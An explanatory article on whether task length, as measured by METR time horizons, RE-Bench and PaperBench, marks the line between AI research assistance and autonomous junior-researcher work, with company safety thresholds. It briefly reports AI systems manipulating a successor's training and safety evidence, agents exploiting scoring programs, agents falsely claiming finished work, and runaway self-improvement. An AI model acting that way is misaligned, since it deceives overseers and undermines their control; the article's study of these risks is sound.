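# Task length as the line between AI research assistance and autonomous junior-researcher work

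## Research assistance, junior-researcher work and the idea of task length

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems, including writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results. It ranges from a language model fixing a bug that a researcher has pointed out to many copies of a model running a whole research programme while people read the results. The job of a junior researcher, who takes a loosely described problem from a supervisor and comes back days or weeks later with something usable, falls somewhere between the two. AI developers and outside evaluators have spent several years trying to tell how close models are to doing that job, partly because companies have written safety rules that depend on the answer.

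A common measure of AI ability is task length, the time a skilled human would need for a piece of work. In early comparisons, AI agents kept up with human experts on machine-learning tasks of an hour or two but fell behind on tasks that took many hours. Some people argued from this gap that models could assist AI researchers but could not do even a junior researcher's job alone. Judging that argument requires knowing what the job involves and what task length measures.

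An agent is a language model that software, called the scaffold, runs in a loop so that the model can take many steps towards a goal. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail for trivial reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tries each new model on a small practice set and adjusts the scaffold before measuring anything, according to its running record of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

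### The parts of a research project

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's staff use agents, divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. Researchers decide what to work on and what to drop, design the idea and its technical specification, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them to colleagues. Real projects repeat these phases several times, since researchers usually return to the design after a disappointing analysis.

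David Rein, a researcher at METR, described an example of such work in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The participant receives a neural network with scrambled embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word or word fragment. The participant must undo the scrambling without being told how it was done. They can look for traces of the old order in the numbers, or train the network a little further and watch how it responds. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently well.

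This task is demanding research assistance. People have already chosen the question, located the fault and decided what counts as success, so the agent's work is mostly building, running and analysing.

Now suppose the same fault turns up unannounced in a working laboratory. A supervisor tells a junior researcher that a model has got worse since last week's changes, and asks for an explanation and a fix. The researcher must first think to suspect the embeddings, rather than the training data or the test itself, and devise an experiment to tell which is at fault. After the eight-hour repair, the researcher must judge whether the model is now good enough or a second fault remains, whether another week on the problem is worth the computing time, and how to write up the result so that others can rely on it. The researcher has no ready-made score to improve, and an early mistake, such as wrongly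 blaming the data, may not show for days.

The repair is the same in both cases, and they differ mostly in the deciding, designing and judging. Research assistance means AI doing pieces of research that a human chooses, specifies and checks. Autonomous junior-researcher work means AI carrying a project of days or weeks from a loose brief to a usable result, with no more supervision than a new hire gets. An agent could ask questions and have weekly meetings, as new hires do, and still qualify, but not if someone had to catch its errors every hour.

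### Why the difference matters for safety

When a model only assists, a person decides whenever the project might change direction. If it carries out whole projects, people no longer make many of those decisions, and the projects may include designing and testing the model's own successor, a prospect known as recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that many safety experts fear this could rapidly make AI systems too capable for people to control, while progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, fails to keep pace.

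A related risk does not depend on runaway growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes AI systems that staff use extensively inside a major AI company. Such systems could have the opportunity to manipulate both the next model's training and the evidence people use to judge whether that model is safe. Anthropic thinks a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge might be enough if the company relies heavily on these systems and they have access to sensitive assets. A junior researcher's level of independence therefore matters in itself, even if one more junior researcher would hardly change a laboratory's pace.

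OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research and help build defences against dangerous systems, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The benefit and the danger come from the same ability, which is a reason to know when a model has it.

### Where companies have drawn the line

Anthropic once set a threshold almost exactly at the level of a junior researcher. In version 2.1 of its policy, in force from 31 March 2025, it split an earlier threshold for AI research in two. The lower level was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", meaning the work of a remote-only researcher, who does the whole job on a computer. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems scale up. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that, as of 10 February 2026, it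 still judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to fall short of the lower level. But confidently ruling that level out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, does not include the entry-level threshold. Anthropic now asks whether AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It considers this threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in substantial part because of automated research, in a way that points to still greater acceleration.

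Doubling here refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder to double than researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold advance overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). The July revision also specifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace flat. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more measurable ones might be sensible. Under the current threshold, agents could do all the junior research in the company without crossing it.

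OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This measures uplift, meaning how much better people work with the model than without it. A model could reach this level by helping with many small tasks, without ever running a project.

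"Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI's leading indicator for it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a jump between model generations, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at "High" and, at "Critical", commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

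The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the leading indicator lacks a criterion. Models already exceed humans in narrow parts of research, so "superhuman" must mean something more, but OpenAI has not specified what. The objection seems right, and it matters because the lagging indicator can only confirm a speed-up that has already gone on for months. These definitions may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

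Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines Google DeepMind's two levels. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends tighter security for the automation level because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more powerful ones quickly. At the acceleration level, it expects the gains to come from systems of models built into people's workflows, so a stolen model would be worth less by itself.

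None of these current thresholds specifies a number of hours, and none describes a single junior researcher. The closest published description of that level is OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher.

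In a podcast interview of 9 April, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguished an AI intern from a full researcher by "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or by how specific a task people have to give it. An intern could carry out a particular technical idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system in 2026 to act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment".

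Span and specificity are different properties, so quoting only the first half of the remark leaves one of them out. Pachocki does think they are related. Later in the interview he observes that even a sharply specified problem becomes open-ended if it takes a year, because the specification doesn't cover what to do on the first day. If he is right, long tasks would test much of what loosely specified tasks test, and length would be a reasonable proxy for independence. The intern is a reason for caution about using length this way. By OpenAI's definition it handles tasks of several days, which is long by any standard in this field, but humans choose and define those tasks, so it remains an assistant in the terms used above.

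### What task length measures

The length of a task is the time skilled people take to complete it. To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks under broadly the same conditions as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For some tasks, it uses expert estimates instead. A model's 50% time horizon, the figure most often reported in the press, is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

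In his interview with AXRP, Rein gives examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of 50 or 100 rows takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing the scrambled embeddings takes about a working day.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, reasonably objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take perhaps a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation is in some sense harder. Task length leaves out the years of study needed to learn the method. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that nearly everyone fails, but they still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A measure based on rare knowledge would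 miss that weakness, whereas time is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein acknowledged that time does not separate the two perfectly. One of METR's long tasks is to attack a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, and knowing the published attacks may help more with that task than being able to keep a long series of steps in order.

Task length is the time a task would take a person, though it is often misread as the time an agent spends working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write in one go what a person would write in stages. But an agent that has been running for three days may be stuck on something a person would finish in a morning. Pachocki's "span of time" refers to how long a system works without much help, while OpenAI's "few days" refers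 to how long a skilled researcher would need, so the two figures need not agree.

Adding up small tasks is the other misreading. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them at the same time. Likewise, trying 200 settings of a training program, when each trial needs an hour of a researcher's attention, is a one-hour task done 200 times. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split. Its example is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The supervisor's question about the worsening model is this kind of task.

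The people who set METR's times start each task without the background that an employee picks up over months. METR therefore compares an eight-hour task to eight hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, and expects that someone who already knew the project would be quicker. This makes the comparison better suited to a junior researcher in the first week than to one in the sixth month. METR varies the length of its tasks but designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Its measurements therefore largely leave out Pachocki's other criterion, how much a person has to spell out beforehand.

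## Timed contests between agents and human experts

The claim that agents keep pace with experts for an hour or two and then fall behind comes mainly from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. They gave the same problems to agents and human experts and compared their scores at different time budgets. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

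People often cite these figures as a finding about long tasks. The way METR calculated them, especially the 32-hour figure, supports a narrower conclusion.

### The RE-Bench experiment

RE-Bench has seven tasks. One is the repair of scrambled embeddings that David Rein described. In another, participants speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. The remaining five are:

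- writing fast code for a graphics processor
- using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one
- building a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- training a small model to answer questions better by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good answers
- writing software that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust

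All seven tasks are open-ended. The participant starts with a poor solution and improves it until time runs out. On most of them, the participant can also run a scoring program at any time to check whether the latest change helped.

The raw scores are in different units, such as seconds for one task and error rates for another, so METR put them on a common scale. The starting solution counts as 0 and a strong reference solution, which METR prepared in advance, counts as 1:

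normalised score = (raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

If the starting solution has a raw score of 20 and the reference solution has 60, a participant who reaches 50 gets (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A participant who reaches 80 gets 1.5, since scores are not capped at 1. METR then averages the normalised scores over the seven tasks.

Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task. METR recruited them through its staff's professional contacts, its own hiring process and outreach to graduate students. Their results varied widely. Experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

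The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, two of the best models at the time. METR used two scaffolds, a general one of its own and AIDE, which drafts many candidate solutions and keeps working on those that score best. The agents could produce and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. One agent wrote GPU code that ran faster than any human expert's.

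That speed accounts for much of the agents' lead at two hours. The human score at that point comes from partway through an eight-hour attempt, when an expert may reasonably still be reading the code or setting up an experiment that won't produce results until later. Someone with only two hours would probably have submitted something sooner. A ratio of four also exaggerates the difference when the lower score is close to zero.

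### Best-of-k and the 32-hour score

METR obtained the longer time budgets in the RE-Bench study by pooling k separate attempts, a method known as best-of-k. The 32-hour results therefore don't come from anyone working on a problem for 32 hours.

An agent with a total budget of two hours gets four 30-minute runs (k = 4), each starting from scratch, and only the highest score counts. Because one set of four might be lucky, evaluators run the agent many more times and average the highest scores from all possible sets of four runs. An eight-hour budget uses sets of 16, and a 32-hour budget uses sets of 64.

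METR's human score for 32 hours is likewise the expected best of four separate eight-hour attempts at the same task, as if four experts had each worked alone for a day.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a score curve this method can produce by itself. Suppose that an agent's half-hour run has a 25% chance of scoring 0.6 and otherwise scores 0. The chance that all k runs fail is 0.75^k, so the expected best score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.75^k). Suppose also that human experts average 0.1 after two hours. After eight hours, half of them have found the right idea and score 1.2, while the other half have missed it and score 0.2. The chance that four experts all miss the idea is 1 in 16, so their expected best score is (1/16) × 0.2 + (15/16) × 1.2, or about 1.14.

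| Total time budget | Agent runs in the pool | Agent score | Human attempts in the pool | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.41 | 1, scored partway through | 0.10 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.60 | 4 | 1.14 |

The invented agent scores four times as high as the human experts when each side has two hours in total, slightly lower at eight hours, and about half as high at 32. METR reported this pattern, but in this example no agent ran for more than half an hour and no person worked for more than eight hours. The agent's score levels off because 0.6 is the best it finds, however often it tries. The human score keeps rising because the experts differ, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right idea.

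The real experts differed in much the same way. METR found that 24% of their attempts overall matched the reference solution. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of four would match it 67% of the time (1 − 0.76^4). This is only a rough estimate of how much pooling alone could raise the human score, because the actual chances varied from task to task.

One expert with 32 hours might do better than the best of four eight-hour attempts, by building on what they learned on the first day, or worse, by spending all four days on an approach that someone starting fresh would have dropped. RE-Bench has no data on which is more common, so its 32-hour figure is weak evidence about how people or agents would do on a four-day project.

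The results also cannot show at what task length agents began to fail, because METR varied the time budget but kept the same seven tasks throughout. An agent that is ahead after two hours has made more progress on a problem that people keep improving all day, which is different from completing a task that takes a person two hours.

The eight-hour comparison is more solid, at least on the human side, because those people worked on one problem for eight hours. The agents of 2024 generally did better with several short runs than with one long run, but even their combined short runs did not quite match what an expert achieved in a day. This is fair evidence that those agents gained less from extra time than people did.

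Pooling also depends on having a scoring program. When a program can rank 64 solutions, picking the best takes almost no effort. If a supervisor had to read 64 reports on why a model had got worse and decide which was right, the reading could easily take more time than the extra runs saved.

### Replicating papers over 48 hours

Five months after RE-Bench, a team at OpenAI recorded people working on one problem for longer than a day. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent had to read a paper, write all the code for its experiments without looking at the original code, and submit a script that would regenerate the results on a fresh machine. The team estimated that each replication takes an expert at least several days.

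An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which breaks the replication into small requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements in total. The score at each higher level of a rubric is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a submission earns 60% on a branch with a weight of 3 and 20% on a branch with a weight of 1, its combined score is (3 × 60 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 50%.

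The participants did not see the rubric, so they had to work out which experiments mattered most and whether their results were close enough to the paper's. This makes PaperBench more like a junior researcher's job than RE-Bench is. People still chose the paper and supplied a page of clarifications from its authors.

Marking one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini language model instead. Compared with expert markers, the model had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines how often the model was right to award a mark with how many of the deserved marks it awarded, and a perfect score is 1.

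For the human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, and screened them with a CV review and a technical test. They worked part-time over four weeks on four of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each. The team matched them to the papers they felt most confident about. After the first week, the team marked every attempt and let only the best one at each paper continue.

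OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers that humans attempted for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. The human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still working to understand the paper. The agent's score hardly changed after the first hour, although the team ran it for 36 hours. Starace and colleagues noted that RE-Bench had shown the same trend.

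This is better evidence for the original claim, because each of these replications was one person's work from start to finish. The scores still involve some pooling, since the human score is the best of three attempts while the o1 score is the average of three runs, which favours the humans. The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so they amount to less than six full days of human labour.

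The human participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the contest compared people with AI help to an AI working alone. In early 2025, the people with AI help did better on these papers, but it is unknown how unaided people would have done.

The results also depended heavily on the scaffold. The first version let agents end the task themselves, and most models did so early, saying either that they had replicated the whole paper or that they had met a problem they could not solve. A second scaffold removed this option and prompted the model to take one step at a time. Over all 20 papers, with a 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised o1's score only to 26.0%.

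Changing the instructions raised o1's score by about 11 percentage points, while another 24 hours added less than two. Its apparent inability to work for long was partly a tendency to stop early, which a better scaffold could fix. The remaining plateau was harder to explain. The team judged that o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it.

The humans scored well above o1, but both were far from a finished replication and had most trouble running the code and getting the right results. After 48 hours, the best human attempts had earned 72.4% of the marks for writing correct code, 20.4% for getting it to run as required and 8.9% for matching the paper's results. After 36 hours, o1 had earned 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%, though apparently over a wider selection of papers.

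### What later models did to the crossover

The models in both contests date from 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026, passes RE-Bench tasks almost every time.

The evidence for this comes from METR's work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced them, reused tasks from RE-Bench, and METR's current set includes five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. To calculate time horizons, METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, depending on its score. In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, four of which were from RE-Bench.

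| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Help a language model solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth task every time. These rates are for single attempts, not the best of k. Agents can now reliably complete the day-long embeddings repair in one attempt.

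The rates come from few attempts, typically eight per task. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% would pass all eight about 6% of the time, so an observed rate of 100% shows only that the agent usually passes. A pass rate also doesn't show how far above the pass mark the agent scored, or whether an expert with another three days would have scored higher.

The model may also have seen the answers, because the five RE-Bench tasks and their solutions are public, with a request that developers not train on them. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the high scores seemed legitimate and pointed out that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation, the repeated improvement of a measurable result, which makes up most of RE-Bench.

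If that is right, the improvement may be narrower than it appears in the table. When Barry left out the public tasks, the model's 50% time horizon fell 40%, from about 12 hours to a little over seven, and the RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Both models failed every attempt at another public task, from METR's larger collection, HCAST. Performance on RE-Bench is therefore an imperfect guide to performance on other tasks of similar length.

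In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. For problems like those in RE-Bench, which have a clear score and take about a day's work, the old crossover between agents and human experts is no longer a good reason to expect an agent to fail.

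Whether an agent that completes a day-long task has matched an expert depends partly on whose times were used to measure the task's length. In its time-horizon work, METR notes that the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning tasks. The contractors were also new to each problem, unlike someone at an AI company who has spent two years on the relevant part of the training code.

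It is hard to say whether a crossover still exists at longer time budgets, because few experiments could reveal one. In July, METR (2026) looked at benchmarks that test how well agents can improve the algorithms used to train AI. Most report either no human baseline or a single human score, at eight or 40 hours. One score shows who is ahead at that point. To see whether people are catching up, researchers need human scores at several points, ideally from the same people working on the same problem for weeks. Such data are expensive to collect.

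METR also questions these benchmarks because their problems are often unlike those at leading AI companies. An agent might find good solutions to textbook problems and still have nothing to add to an algorithm that specialists have tuned for years. Quickly trying many standard improvements gets an agent far on a neglected problem, but people have already tried them on a heavily tuned one.

### Measuring people and agents together

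An agent can now reliably pass several of these tasks, and researchers work with agents all day, so a contest between agents and experts shows less about how research gets done. The natural alternative is to measure uplift, which is how much agents increase researchers' productivity. METR considers it very difficult to run an experiment that estimates uplift accurately, but researchers' own estimates are easier to get. Researchers estimated about a fourfold gain in Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview and about a twofold gain in a METR study. Both Anthropic and METR urge great caution about these figures.

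In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same problem and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of problem as one of the seven original RE-Bench problems.

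A fixed task avoids a problem in studies of everyday work, where people with a better model may take on harder projects. Random assignment makes it less likely that the stronger researchers all get the newer model, although this can still happen by chance in a small group.

People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is the gain from switching to the newer model, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The figure also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's "High" threshold, because that threshold is measured against how researchers worked in 2024.

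A speed-up can also go with a fairly small difference in results. Suppose that people with the older model cut a script's runtime from ten minutes to four in the first 4.4 hours, and to three and a half minutes by the end of the day. If people with the newer model reached three and a half minutes after 4.4 hours, they would count as 1.8 times as fast, although their script would be only half a minute quicker than the other group's at that point. Improvements take longer to find late in an optimisation task, so a slight advantage at that stage can save hours.

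Measuring only active human time also affects the comparison. PaperBench included the hours when a participant's machine was running experiments unattended, whereas METR counted only the hours the person worked. A model that can be left alone for longer therefore looks better on METR's measure, even if the whole job takes just as long. METR's measure suits a laboratory where researchers' attention is scarce. If a project is limited by computing power or by waiting for training runs to finish, saving researchers' time would speed it up by a factor of less than 1.8.

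The pilot measured research assistance, because both groups had a person involved throughout and METR had chosen the problem and what counted as an improvement. A larger speed-up could mean that the newer model needed less guidance or that it followed the same guidance faster. Only needing less guidance would bring it closer to doing a junior researcher's job alone.

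## How a time horizon is estimated

METR estimates a time horizon by giving an agent tasks of very different lengths and finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. In its contests with human experts, METR instead kept the tasks fixed and varied the hours. People often quote time horizons, such as the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as if they were precise. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, objected to this in a January note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits. The way METR calculates the number explains his objection.

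### The tasks and the people who time them

The original collection in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, most of them from HCAST, take from about a minute to around 30 hours. One of these is a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are from RE-Bench. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes.

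METR times contractors on most of the HCAST tasks, recording their screens and audio. It pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Of about 460 attempts in the original study, 286 succeeded and passed METR's checks for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, timed by a clock that stopped as soon as they chose an answer. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours long because everyone worked on them for about that long. An agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

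METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the measured times about 25% longer, so the choice of average noticeably affects the horizon.

If nobody tried a task or everyone who tried it failed, METR has to use an estimated time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that such tasks make up 29% of the enlarged collection. The share is higher among the long tasks, most of which Kwa says have no human baseline. A strong model's horizon therefore depends heavily on estimated times, because the long tasks are the ones it still fails.

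The contractors' times also reflect their lack of context, the background knowledge that a regular employee has. For example, a package's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR measured how much this matters on five issues from one of its own code repositories. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. Three agents tried on the same issues did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, which supports METR's comparison with a new hire. At those ratios, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. Five issues are too few to give a conversion rate, and the gap should be smaller on METR's usual tasks, which need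 little context. The gap is still larger than the effect of any statistical correction that METR or its critics have proposed.

### From pass rates to a curve

In the original study, METR ran each agent about eight times on every task, and it now plans six runs per task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR rescores those if necessary. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, so the data for each task are its length and the agent's pass rate.

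METR then fits a curve that predicts the pass rate from the length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task length. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and an extra hour matters much more for a one-hour task than for a 25-hour one.

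Written as odds, the formula is easier to read:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose a task is half as long as the model's horizon. If β is 1, the odds of success are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If β is 2, the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

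Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and the 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes. At 80%, the term 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so 70 = 720 × (1/4)^(1/β). Rearranging gives 1/β = ln(720/70) / ln 4, or about 1.68, so β is about 0.59. The horizon at any other success rate can then be calculated from h and β.

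| Predicted success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length lowering the odds of success by only about a third. The model's predicted success rate on 24-hour tasks is therefore still 40%, and the fit shows no length at which success drops suddenly. But the model also fails about one in five tasks that take little more than an hour, which is why Kwa warns against reading a 50% horizon as the length of task that people can safely delegate. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

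METR's data cannot support the 19-second figure, although the arithmetic is correct. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. On 300 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three and an agent with a rate of 95% would fail about 15, so the two would be easy to tell apart. On 20 tasks, the 99% agent would have an 82% chance of passing them all and the 95% agent would have a 36% chance, so a perfect score would not show which of the two METR had tested.

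Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks affect its predictions for easy ones. A model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even though it has become no worse at anything. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than a theory of how a model's reasoning breaks down. A different formula, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take, ranked the models in much the same order on those problems.

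### What failing half the time looks like

In practice, a 50% success rate falls somewhere between an even chance on every task and consistent success on half the tasks with consistent failure on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reported that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

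Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If only task length and luck decided the outcome, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all fails. The actual share was 83%.

An agent that fails a research task will often fail it again, so retrying helps less than the 50% figure would suggest if failures were random. A supervisor who learns which kinds of task the agent can do could rely on it to succeed at those well over half the time. The time horizon averages over the tasks the agent can and can't do, so it doesn't show which are which.

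### How far the estimate moves

In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). To calculate the interval, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval accounts for luck in which tasks METR built, but not for errors in the human times or a poor choice of curve.

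The upper end of the interval is so high because the collection has few tasks that Opus 4.6 consistently fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. A random sample that leaves out the hardest few tasks contains almost no evidence of the length at which success drops below half.

Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons under other assumptions in his March note for METR on modelling choices. The table gives his results for Opus 4.6, some of them calculated from the percentage changes he reported.

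| Calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Same, counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| One value of β for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 50 minutes |
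| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

Every alternative in the table lowers the 50% horizon, and most raise the 80% horizon. The 50% estimates fall on both sides of an eight-hour working day. If the line for autonomous work is drawn at a day-long task, Opus 4.6 could therefore fall above or below it, depending on choices that Barry considers about equally reasonable.

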